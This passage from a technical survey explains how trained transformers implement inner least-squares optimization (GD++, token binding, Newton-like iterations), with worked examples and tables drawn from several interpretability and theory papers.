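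Later theory arrived at the same form by another route. Ahn and colleagues looked for critical points of the training loss, which are settings of the weights where the loss is flat in every direction and training can come to rest. They let each layer rescale the gradient by any matrix $A_\ell$ and transform the inputs by any matrix $B_\ell$, but fixed the other weights. For inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and rules with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, they showed that one can bring the gradient of the loss as close to zero as one likes with

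$$A_\ell = a_\ell\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad B_\ell = b_\ell\, I .$$

If the inputs vary equally in all directions, these weights implement GD++. When Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional tasks, the loss approached zero and the matrices approached this form. The step sizes grew from layer to layer, as expected if the later inputs are better conditioned. But the theorem doesn't show that weights of this form minimize the loss, and the loss has other critical points.

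The most direct reply to the objection starts from trained weights. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. They removed attention heads, set small weights to zero and rounded the rest to a few shared values, checking that performance held up. One head and three numbers per layer were enough. In the regression case, the update rule they derived from these weights is GD++. The derived rule reproduced the network's activations at each layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. This approach left them much less freedom to pick an algorithm that happened to fit, although they knew about GD++, so the replication was not blind.

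Lutz and colleagues nevertheless doubt that "gradient descent" is the right description, because a transformer maps data to data and never operates on a model's parameters. For linear networks, the two descriptions are compatible. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that the label slot in every layer equals a multiple of the original label, minus the prediction of some linear rule $w$. Because this holds for any transformer weights, even random ones, evidence of gradient descent has to come from how the rule changes between layers, not from its existence.

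### What loops can and cannot learn

Proofs that training reaches a multi-step algorithm mainly cover looped networks that cannot run GD++. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, restricted the weights so that the inputs never change. Under this restriction, the best network with $L$ loops takes $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ for long contexts. For inputs with identity covariance, they proved that gradient flow gets near this solution, but their error bound was no better than what a single step achieves. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improved the bound and showed that two loops beat one layer.

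Even under this restriction, the best algorithm can be unusual. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) works out the case of two loops and two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the context, the optimal preconditioner only rescales the gradient, but with 15 or more it also rotates it. The rotation adds a component perpendicular to the gradient, which leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so it affects the path of descent more than the objective. The number of gradient steps can also differ from the number of layers. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a three-layer linear network whose output approximately matches two gradient steps.

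*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses looped layers that leave the inputs unchanged. A single preconditioned step solves the task when all contexts are long and share one covariance, so further layers add nothing, but extra layers keep reducing the error if the covariance differs between contexts.

Depth can also increase the error caused by the fixed step size described in the previous section. In the analysis by Bordelon and colleagues, a network trained on covariance $\Sigma$ and tested on $\Sigma'$ multiplies the error in its rule by $I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$ in every layer. Doubling all inputs makes this factor −3, so one layer triples the error and five layers multiply it by 243. The size of this problem depends on how the network was trained. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) shows that running a linear layer more times during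 training pushes its weights toward gradient descent that works on any dataset. This improves results on shifted data even when the error on the training distribution is already zero.

Looped networks also learn iterative methods for other problems, with the task determining what they compute in each case. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) proves that looped networks trained to predict a dataset's principal components, the directions in which it varies most, learn the power method. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), networks with 5, 10 and 20 loops learned to fit logistic regression, which predicts classes instead of numbers. Those with more loops could take more steps, and they did better.

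### When the noise level varies

Noisy tasks complicate this division of labour because the right ridge penalty changes with the noise level, which can differ between contexts. Vladymyrov and colleagues drew the noise level $\sigma$ for each context uniformly between zero and a maximum. They trained unrestricted linear networks and networks that could only run GD++ on contexts of 20 examples in 10 dimensions. The table gives each loss minus the loss of ridge regression that uses the true noise level.

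| Layers | No noise, GD++ | No noise, unrestricted | $\sigma$ up to 5, GD++ | $\sigma$ up to 5, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | 1.768 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| 2 | 0.341 | 0.264 | 0.366 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.344 | 0.117 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.344 | 0.065 |
| 7 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.344 | 0.047 |

Without noise, GD++ is a good but imperfect description, since an unrestricted two-layer network does noticeably better. With varying noise, GD++ stops improving after three layers. Its errors resemble those of ridge regression with a single penalty for all contexts, which has an excess loss of 0.365. The unrestricted seven-layer network does slightly better than ridge regression with a tuned estimate of each context's noise, at 0.049.

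The unrestricted networks can do this because their attention scores can also depend on the labels. A layer can sum the squared labels, which tend to be larger when there is more noise, and shrink every label by an amount that depends on the sum. If the inputs are spread evenly, ridge regression is roughly the least-squares rule multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.44 for $\sigma = 5$, so shrinking the labels alone achieves much of the adjustment needed for noise. Layers can also mix labels into the inputs, which shortens later gradient steps when the noise is high.

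For noiseless tasks, depth changes the algorithm but not the objective. GD++ approaches the same least-squares solution as plain gradient descent, but faster. When all contexts have the same noise, the step sizes can encode one fixed penalty. When the noise varies between contexts, depth also changes the objective. Two-layer networks still behaved as if every context had the same intermediate noise level, but with three or more layers the effective penalty varied with the noise in the context. The weights of such a network show how the penalty is set, but writing down the loss for a particular forward pass also requires the context.

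## Transformers trained to predict the next state of a dynamical system

The networks in the experiments so far were trained on regression itself, so it is not very surprising that they learned to regress. Language models, by contrast, are trained only to predict the next token of a sequence. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers on this task, with vectors instead of words, and looked for a least-squares loss inside them.

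### Three kinds of sequence

The sequences come from dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule turns each state into the next one. A state $h_t$ produces an observation $s_t$, and the network has to predict each observation from the earlier ones:

$$h_{t+1} = W^* f^*(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad s_t = C^* h_t + \text{noise}.$$

The first state is a random Gaussian vector. The matrix $W^*$ is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

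In the linear, fully observed systems, $f^*$ and $C^*$ are the identity, and each observation is $W^*$ times the previous one plus noise. In the partly observed systems, the state has 15 coordinates but the transformer receives only 5 random linear combinations of them, so a single observation leaves the next one uncertain. In the nonlinear systems, the state passes through a small neural network $f^*$ before $W^*$ acts on it.

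Von Oswald and colleagues drew a new $W^*$ and $C^*$ for every sequence, so the network must infer the current rule from the context, as in the regression tasks. The base objective is the squared prediction error summed over all positions in the sequence.

### A new loss at every position

The simplest useful model predicts $s_{t+1}$ as $\Phi s_t$, where $\Phi$ is a matrix. The hypothesis was that the trained network fits such a matrix to the transitions that have occurred so far, by reducing

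$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac12 \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2 ,$$

and then applies it to the current observation. Every new observation adds a transition, so each position has its own loss. For linear, fully observed systems, the matrix that minimizes $L_t$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of $W^*$.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the one before. Its transitions are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the same pairs that formed the regression context in the earlier examples. The current number, 4, is the query. Least squares gives $\Phi = 2$, so the predicted next number is 8.

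The construction for a single linear attention layer carries over almost unchanged. Suppose each token holds the current observation, the previous observation and an empty slot for the prediction. The keys come from the previous observations, the values come from the observations that followed them, and the query is $s_t$. The layer adds the result of one gradient step to the empty slot. A causal mask restricts each position to its own past, which gives every position the right loss, so one layer takes the gradient steps for all positions in parallel.

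But an ordinary sequence has only one observation per token. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on ordinary sequences must first bring neighbouring observations together.

### Binding neighbouring observations

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this in seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and feedforward layers. They used linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. In transformers trained on linear, fully observed systems, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered observation 49 almost perfectly. The error rose quickly for observations further back, as expected if the layer binds only neighbouring observations.

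The attention weights are consistent with the probe results. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, the first-layer heads attend almost only to the current and previous positions, regardless of the observations. The layer's output is also most sensitive to changes in the observations at these two positions. Von Oswald and colleagues call this mechanism token binding. It turns the sequence into input-target pairs that later layers can fit a model to.

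In the partly observed systems, the probes recovered the previous four observations. A short calculation explains why the network needs more of them. Stack the last $k$ observations into one long vector $z_t$. Without noise, $z_t = O_k h_{t-k+1}$, where the matrix $O_k$ depends on $W^*$ and $C^*$. If $z_t$ has at least as many coordinates as the hidden state, it generally determines that state, and

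$$z_{t+1} = \Phi_k z_t, \qquad \Phi_k = O_k W^* O_k^{\dagger},$$

where $O_k^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $O_k$. The problem is linear again, and least squares on the stacked vectors can solve it. With 15 hidden coordinates and 5 observed ones, three observations are enough in the noiseless case. With noise, older observations can still add information, and networks with wider internal vectors did copy more of them.

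For the nonlinear systems, the network can fit a linear model to $f^*(s_t)$ instead of $s_t$. The function $f^*$ is the same for every sequence, so the feedforward layers can learn it during training. Probes for the transformed observations became more accurate as training went on, especially in the early feedforward layers, and binding followed.

The inner objective is therefore a least-squares loss in all three cases, but the early layers determine which vectors are its inputs and targets. Someone who examined only the later layers would learn that the loss is least-squares, but not which inputs and targets it uses.

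### An algorithm for many layers

Stacking several copies of the one-layer construction works less well here than in the regression task, where the same fitted rule updates every context label. With a causal mask, an early token can use only the few transitions before it, so its remaining error comes from a different and usually worse rule than a later token's. The next layer would sum errors from many different rules, making the algorithm biased and probably slower than ordinary gradient descent.

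Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues avoids this problem by working on the query instead of the targets. Its objective is $L_t$ with a ridge penalty, $L_t(\Phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$. Writing the past inputs $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ as the columns of a matrix $S$, the prediction of the best $\Phi$ is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)\,\tilde s_t, \qquad \tilde s_t = (SS^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} s_t .$$

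The sum in brackets is what a single gradient step from zero produces. All the difficulty lies in $\tilde s_t$, the preconditioned input, because it requires the inverse of a matrix that changes at every position. The layers approach it by repeated correction:

$$\tilde s \;\leftarrow\; \tilde s + \alpha\,\big(s_t - (SS^\top + \lambda I)\,\tilde s\big).$$

The correction is zero exactly when $\tilde s$ is the desired vector. The product $SS^\top \tilde s$ equals $\sum_{t'} s_{t'}\langle s_{t'}, \tilde s\rangle$, so linear attention can compute it with past observations as keys and values and the current estimate as the query. The past observations stay the same from layer to layer, so the causal mask does not interfere with this computation. A final layer takes one gradient step using the corrected input. With more layers, the prediction approaches that of exact ridge regression. Adding a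 multiple of the previous correction, as in Chebyshev iteration, speeds up convergence.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4 with no penalty, $SS^\top$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the preconditioned input is $4/5 = 0.8$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a first estimate of 0.4, three successive corrections give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. The final step multiplies the estimate by $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 = 10$, so a network that stopped after zero, one, two or three corrections would predict 4, 6, 7 or 7.5, approaching the correct answer of 8.

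Ordinary gradient descent on $\Phi$, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, gives the same four predictions after one to four steps, because the basic version of the algorithm is gradient descent with the calculation done in a different order. The basic version differs from GD++, in which every layer updates the labels and the inputs together.

### Evidence from linear attention networks

To test the second stage separately, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks made only of linear attention layers on linear, fully observed systems. Each input token already held both neighbouring observations, so these networks did not have to learn binding.

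The single trained layer reached the same loss as one gradient step on $L_t$, and its matrices visibly had the constructed form. With a tuned step size and tuned starting weights $\Phi_0$, a gradient step reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly. As before, averaging the trained and constructed weights left the performance almost unchanged. The matrices also contained a faint second pattern, which von Oswald and colleagues attribute to a slightly modified inner objective. So $L_t$ describes the loss this layer reduces very well, but perhaps not completely.

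Six-layer networks are harder to interpret. Each attention head has two matrix products containing 3,200 numbers in total. Von Oswald and colleagues divided these products into square blocks, replaced each diagonal entry in the relevant blocks with the average of that block's diagonal, and set everything else to zero. This reduced the total across all 24 heads from 76,800 numbers to 384, or 16 per head. The compressed network matched the trained network's loss, and a network using the average of the two sets of weights performed almost as well. Each remaining block only scales a vector, so the network treats all directions alike.

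The compression shows that the learned algorithm is simple in form, but not which algorithm it is. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the compressed formula as convoluted and could not derive Proposition 2 from it. They instead used probes, one set for the next observation $s_{t+1}$ and another for the preconditioned input $\tilde s_t$. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer contexts.

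The matrix $W^*$ changes with every sequence, so no fixed linear probe could read $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ alone. If a probe can decode $s_{t+1}$ from the network's activations, the network has already applied something it inferred about the current rule. But any method that improves its prediction layer by layer would pass this test. Decoding the preconditioned input gives more specific evidence for the proposed algorithm, because a network that predicted in some other way would probably not compute it.

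The probes also show that Proposition 2 only partly describes the trained networks. In its pure form, a prediction appears only in the last layer, whereas the trained networks improve their predictions gradually across layers. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude that the trained networks implement a hybrid that lowers $L_t$ and improves the conditioning of the problem at the same time. This is plausible, but probes show only that a quantity is present in the activations, not that later layers use it.

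A network with $k$ layers also had almost the same error, at every context length, as $k$ steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The two error curves could have differed, because von Oswald and colleagues tuned the algorithm's parameters to minimize prediction error, not to imitate the network. Still, equal average errors are weaker evidence than equal predictions. Together, the results make it likely that deep linear networks solve a least-squares problem iteratively, but the exact sequence of steps is less certain than for one layer.

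### The same tests on full transformers

The full transformers, which received ordinary sequences, gave similar results. Probes for the next observation and the preconditioned input again improved with depth. On linear, fully observed systems, the error of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the algorithm. The three-layer match is stronger evidence because three layers still leave room for improvement, whereas two methods can have similar errors just because both are close to the best possible.

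For the other two kinds of system, von Oswald and colleagues gave the comparison algorithm the right variables in advance, using stacked observations in the partly observed case and the generator's own $f^*$ in the nonlinear case. Its error closely followed that of seven-layer transformers. These comparisons support the view that the second stage is least squares, but the evidence that the network finds suitable variables by itself comes from the probes.

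In a control where every sequence had the same matrix $W^*$ and only the starting state varied, the tests for in-context fitting came out negative. A single trained layer did far better than one gradient step, its weights had a less regular structure, and in six-layer networks the probes for preconditioned inputs barely improved with depth. These networks had learned the fixed matrix in training, so they did not have to fit it from each sequence. The signs of in-context fitting returned in another variation, where $W^*$ shrank the state over time instead of preserving its length.

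### Labelled examples and false pairs

Von Oswald and colleagues next gave the trained transformers a task that had played no part in their training. They presented linear regression problems as sequences

$$x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n$$

and measured how well the network predicted each label after its input. The inputs were Gaussian, and each label was $y_i = Wx_i$, with $W$ drawn in the same way as in training. The network's weights did not change. The rule was therefore of a familiar kind, but the arrangement was new. In the training sequences, every observation led to the next, whereas here $y_i$ has nothing to do with $x_{i+1}$.

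The networks' error rose at first but then fell as the sequence grew longer, so they could use the examples. It remained above what is achievable from the true pairs alone. Both effects occur because the first layer still binds every token to its predecessor. As a result, $n$ examples yield $n$ true pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and $n-1$ false pairs $(y_i, x_{i+1})$, and the later layers fit a single rule to all of them.

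The earlier example shows the effect. The labelled pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with the query 3 become the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. Binding neighbours gives the true pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also the false pairs (2, 2) and (4, 3), the second of which involves the query itself. Least squares on all four finds

$$\Phi = \frac{2 + 4 + 8 + 12}{1 + 4 + 4 + 16} = 1.04$$

and predicts 3.12 instead of 6.

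More examples do not remove the problem. The target in a false pair is independent of the input, so the best prediction for it is zero. On average, the false pairs therefore act like a ridge penalty that grows in proportion to the amount of true data. In the experiment, inputs and labels have the same average size, so exact least squares on all the pairs converges to $W/2$. Even with unlimited context, it would predict half the right answer, and its squared error would be a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

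The initial rise happens for a related reason. When there are fewer pairs than coordinates, least squares can fit every pair exactly, including the false ones, whose targets are random. The resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of the few true pairs.

Von Oswald and colleagues checked this account by running ordinary least squares on the true and false pairs together. Its error also rose before it fell, in a curve resembling the transformer's. This control contains no neural network, so knowing the objective and how the first layer builds its data was enough to reproduce the failure. Researchers had already observed a similar early rise in large language models, and false pairs are one possible cause.

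Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the error considerably by placing a separator token between consecutive examples, so that $y_i$ no longer stood next to $x_{i+1}$. They trained this single token with the network's weights frozen. Adding a trained prefix of 20 tokens at the start of the sequence reduced the error further, especially for the first few examples.

Fitting every transition was the right way to predict the next observation in training. The regression task introduces the wrong data into the same inner objective, but the network still optimizes it competently. This case resembles the red-door agent more closely than the network that ignored label noise does, because researchers have evidence about the mechanism as well as the behaviour. The mismatch arises because nothing in training distinguished fitting every neighbouring pair from fitting only the pairs that belong together.

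### When training provably finds the gradient step

The experiments do not explain why training produces a gradient step or when it will fail to. The first theoretical results assumed a restricted form for the layer. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proved that, under such restrictions, the best single linear attention layer takes one gradient step from zero. For sequences of up to $T_{\max}$ tokens, the best step size approaches $3/(2T_{\max})$.

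This value is a compromise because a layer that adds up transitions without dividing by their number uses one step size for all positions, while the ideal step at position $t$ is about $1/t$. With this value, the layer's predictions are too small early in a long sequence and about 50% too large at the end.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) removed this difficulty by dividing by $t-1$, and analysed the course of training as well as its best outcome. Their sequences follow $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$ without noise. $W$ is diagonal and its entries are random complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates in the complex plane by its own fixed angle at each step. Each token given to the layer already combines neighbouring observations. They train the layer by gradient flow on the average next-token loss, and the relevant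 weight matrices start as multiples of the identity, $aI$ for the key-query product and $bI$ for the value-projection product.

The result holds under two conditions on the distribution of the first token $x_1$. First, the average must be zero for every product of powers of up to four different coordinates in which at least one coordinate appears only to the first power. Second, certain higher moments must be finite and equal across coordinates. Both hold if the coordinates are independent with the same mean-zero distribution and those moments are finite, as when the coordinates are Gaussian.

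Under this condition, the gradients of all off-diagonal entries remain zero. The matrices stay multiples of the identity, and training only has to find the two numbers $a$ and $b$. The loss is not convex in them, but it depends only on how far the product $ab$ is from its best value, and gradient flow reaches that value:

$$ab = \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2 + r\,\kappa_3}, \qquad r = \frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{T-2}}{T-2} .$$

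Here $T$ is the length of the training sequences, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the averages of the fourth and sixth powers of a starting coordinate, and $\kappa_3$ sums mixed moments of different coordinates. The trained layer takes one gradient step on $L_t$ from zero, with step size $ab/(t-1)$. A proof about training therefore establishes the inner objective in this setting, so it does not need to be inferred from the finished network.

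### A correct gradient step with a wrong prediction

Zheng and colleagues also proved that this step can predict badly however long the context is. In a long sequence, contributions from coordinates that turn at different speeds cancel out, so the prediction for coordinate $j$ is the correct next value multiplied by $ab\,x_{1j}^2$, where $x_{1j}$ is its starting value. The prediction is right only if $x_{1j}^2 = 1/(ab)$, but starting values differ between sequences while $ab$ stays fixed.

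For Gaussian starting tokens with variance $\sigma^2$ and long training sequences,

$$ab \to \frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

A coordinate that starts at $\sigma$ therefore receives one fifth of the correct prediction, while one that starts at $3\sigma$ receives nine fifths. The ratio of the prediction to the correct value averages one fifth. The step is so short because squared error gives most weight to large coordinates, for which a longer step would overshoot badly. Even with the best step size, the squared error is 40% of what it would be if the model always predicted zero.

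Least squares would recover $W$ exactly from enough noiseless transitions, so the context contains the necessary information. The layer cannot use this information because it applies the same fixed step to problems that need different ones. The regression layer trained on inputs of many sizes has the same limitation.

Zheng and colleagues worked out exactly when one step is enough. The preconditioning by $ab$ has to suit every possible starting token, and common distributions do not meet this requirement. One distribution that meets it places a single nonzero value, $c$ or $-c$, in a random coordinate. The square of that value is always $c^2$, the step size becomes $1/c^2$, and the prediction is correct when the context is long. Simulations with five-dimensional sequences of 100 tokens confirmed both results. The theorem does not cover random initial weights. When training started from them,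 the matrices were still nearly diagonal but could scale different coordinates differently, and prediction accuracy did not change.

Without the condition on starting tokens, training may not find a plain gradient step at all. Zheng and colleagues studied sequences that always start with a vector of ones. If one blocks the gradients of the off-diagonal entries, training still leads to a plain gradient step. Without this intervention, those gradients are nonzero at the plain solution, so training cannot settle there. In simulations, it settled on dense matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with strong diagonals, and the prediction became

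$$\hat x_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} W_2\, x_{i+1}x_i^{*}\, W_1\, x_t ,$$

where $x_i^{*}$ is the conjugate transpose of $x_i$. The sum still contains the gradient of $L_t$ at zero, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ now transform it from both sides. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a kind of preconditioned gradient descent. They have no proof of where training ends in this case, so the description of the inner computation rests on the simulated weights.

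## Standard transformers with softmax attention

Researchers can read the weights of some simplified transformers as gradient steps, but these networks leave out much of the standard architecture. A standard transformer has softmax attention, several heads per layer, feedforward layers and layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a fixed spread. It usually receives inputs and labels as separate tokens. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) gives two reasons why findings from simplified networks may not carry over: the architectures differ, and a network that can express an algorithm may still fail to learn it from data.

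### Gradient steps through a softmax

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax layer on the same regression task as their linear one. With one head, it could not match the loss of a gradient step, however they tuned the training. They trace the problem to an offset that the softmax adds. Suppose a head scores each context input by $c\,\langle x_i, x_\star\rangle$ with a small $c$. Since $e^z \approx 1 + z$ for small $z$, the head returns approximately

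$$\bar y + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\langle x_i - \bar x,\, x_\star\rangle ,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over the context. The sum is a gradient step on centred inputs, but the average label $\bar y$ has no place in it. For the context (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query 3, a head with $c = 0.1$ returns 3.15, of which 3 is just the average label.

A second head can remove the offset. With $c = -0.1$ it returns 2.85, and subtracting this from 3.15 leaves 0.30, which later weights can scale up. Trained two-head layers behave very similarly. When von Oswald and colleagues added the heads' key-query matrices, each scaled by its effect on the output, the unwanted entries nearly cancelled and left a diagonal matrix like the one in their construction. The second head lowered the loss sharply and brought the fitted rules much closer to those of gradient descent, but the layer still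 fell short of a gradient step. Layer normalization also worsened the loss and the match to gradient descent, and extra heads helped little when it was used.

Softmax is useful when inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens. A two-layer network trained on such sequences used its first layer to merge each input with its label, so it reached the loss of only one gradient step rather than two. Von Oswald and colleagues could not train this network with linear attention in the first layer.

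*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* proves that a softmax layer can learn a gradient step for logistic regression when its training target is the result of one such step. The proof doesn't show that the layer would learn the step from labels alone.

### From one gradient step to least squares

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied deeper softmax transformers. They first proved that there are weights with which a transformer implements each of two methods. Their proofs combine four operations that each fit in one transformer layer: copying numbers to a later token, multiplying matrices stored in a token, dividing by a stored number, and applying a fixed affine map. A constant number of layers can take one gradient step on a single example, with or without a ridge penalty,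 using token vectors whose length grows only in proportion to the input dimension $d$.

The other construction computes ridge regression exactly by adding one example at a time. If $A$ is the matrix built from $\lambda I$ and the examples so far, the Sherman–Morrison formula updates its inverse when a new input $x$ arrives:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x} .$$

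The update divides by a number instead of inverting a matrix. In the running example with $\lambda = 1$, the inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 after the input 1, and to 1/6 after the input 2. Multiplying by $1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 = 10$ gives the weight 5/3 and the prediction 5, which match ridge regression. The tokens must now hold a matrix, so their size grows with $d^2$. Each example also needs its own group of layers. A context of 40 examples would take far more layers than any network in the experiments had, so trained networks must be using a method that needs fewer layers.

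Akyürek and colleagues compared trained networks with several textbook methods, looking at both their predictions and the linear rules those predictions imply. On noiseless tasks with eight-dimensional inputs, a 16-layer network agreed closely with least squares at almost every context length, with a normalized squared difference below 0.01. Nearest neighbours and simple gradient methods matched the network clearly less well. The agreement with least squares held even with fewer than eight examples, when many rules fit the data perfectly and the network's implied rule was close to the one with the smallest norm. On noisy tasks, for every combination of variances tested, the best match was ridge regression with the penalty that Bayesian statistics prescribes, which is the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the rules' weights.

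Smaller networks behaved differently, even without noise. A one-layer network was closest to a single gradient step, though not close in absolute terms. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Shallow networks may match ridge regression because they have too few layers to finish fitting plain least squares, rather than because their inner loss contains a penalty. In a direction where the loss has curvature $s$, $k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from zero on plain least squares recover the fraction $1-(1-\eta s)^k$ of the rule, while ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ recovers $s/(s+\lambda)$. Both recover most of the rule where the curvature is large and little where it is small, so stopping early can look like a penalty. The result for noisy tasks is better evidence of a penalty, because those networks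 had ample depth and the penalty varied with the noise.

Akyürek and colleagues also probed the activations of a network trained on four-dimensional tasks for $X^\top y$, the sum of inputs weighted by their labels, and for the least-squares weights. Probes recovered $X^\top y$ from about layer 7 and the weights from about layer 12. The probes worked much less well on a control network whose training tasks all shared one rule. This order fits a method that collects products of inputs and labels before solving for the rule, but both constructed methods do this, so the probe results don't distinguish between them. The best probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes, so they may do part of the calculation themselves.

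### Newton iterations across the layers

We can learn little about how fast a method converges from its final predictions, because every method that converges to least squares ends up with the same answer. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore compared predictions layer by layer in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using the 12-layer architecture and training setup of Garg and colleagues.

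Their main candidate was Iterative Newton's method, which approaches the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ through repeated multiplication:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

Newton's iteration starts from a small multiple of $S$. In the running example, $S = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$. Starting from $M_0 = 0.1$, the predictions for the query 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent on the summed loss with step size 0.1 also begins with 3 and 4.5, but continues with 5.25 and 5.63. Each gradient step halves the remaining error, whereas each Newton step squares the fraction of the error that remains, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

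To get a prediction from every layer, Fu and colleagues froze the network and trained a new linear readout on each layer's activations. They then looked for the number of iterations that produced errors most similar to the layer's across a sequence, measured by cosine similarity. For gradient descent, they tried one step and then multiples of 50.

| Layer | Best-matching Newton iterations | Similarity | Best-matching gradient steps | Similarity |
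|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 | 0.870 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.927 | 50 | 0.905 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.980 | about 200 | 0.974 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.993 | 900 or more | 0.986 |

Each middle layer makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations, while the number of gradient descent steps needed to match the network grows roughly exponentially with depth. Some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The trend stops after layer 9 because the network and Newton's method have both nearly reached the least-squares solution.

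The similarity scores alone are weak evidence for Newton's method. In the later layers the two columns barely differ, and when Fu and colleagues compared the implied linear rules instead of the errors, gradient descent matched the last layer slightly better, at 0.978 against 0.974. The case for Newton's method rests on how fast the network improves across its layers, which is faster than one plain gradient step per layer could achieve. The readouts are unlikely to have produced this improvement, since a linear readout cannot iterate, and the same procedure showed no improvement across the layers of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network.

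Fu and colleagues also trained on ill-conditioned data, for which the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others. The inputs had variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, and the directions were drawn at random for every sequence, so no fixed preconditioner could suit them all. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer network still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it did on evenly spread inputs. This is hard to explain unless the network measures the curvature of each context and corrects for it.

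The layers also kept pace with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the inverse from successive gradients, so the match with Newton's method does not show that the network uses that method in particular. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, using a modified attention layer without the softmax. With 12 layers, this construction could run only four iterations, but the trained network matches about 20, so its weights must work differently.

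### One loss at two speeds

First-order methods use only the gradient of the loss, while second-order methods also use its curvature, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Using curvature helps a method choose better steps but doesn't change where the minimum is, so both kinds can reduce the same least-squares loss.

The connection is even closer for least squares, where $k$ iterations of Newton's method starting from $M_0 = \eta I$ give exactly the same rule as $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ from zero. In the running example, three iterations and eight gradient steps both predict 5.98. Fu and colleagues started from a multiple of $S$ instead, which makes the correspondence less exact in higher dimensions. Replacing gradient descent with Newton's method therefore changes the account of the network's computation, but not the account of its inner objective.

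GD++ narrows the gap further because it also corrects for the curvature of each context. The degree of the polynomial that describes the remaining error gives a rough comparison with Newton's method. Five layers of GD++ reach degree 121, and six Newton iterations reach 128. Twelve layers of GD++ reach about the same degree as 17 Newton iterations, close to the roughly 20 that the trained network matches. A high degree allows fast convergence but does not guarantee it, so this comparison does not show that softmax networks run GD++.

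Fu and colleagues note that the second-order convergence speed of such a variant of gradient descent supports their claim. Much of the apparent dispute is therefore about plain gradient descent, which also fails to describe deep linear networks. The exact update in each layer is still unknown. Fu and colleagues compared the network with plain and online gradient descent, conjugate gradients and several Newton-like methods, but not with GD++.

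### A formula in place of steps

Layer normalization gives a network another way to reach the least-squares answer. For a straight line with an intercept and one input variable, the least-squares prediction at a query $u$ is

$$\hat y = \bar y + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the context inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the labels. Linear attention can compute $C$ and $V$, but it cannot divide. Layer normalization can, because it divides the numbers in a token by their standard deviation.

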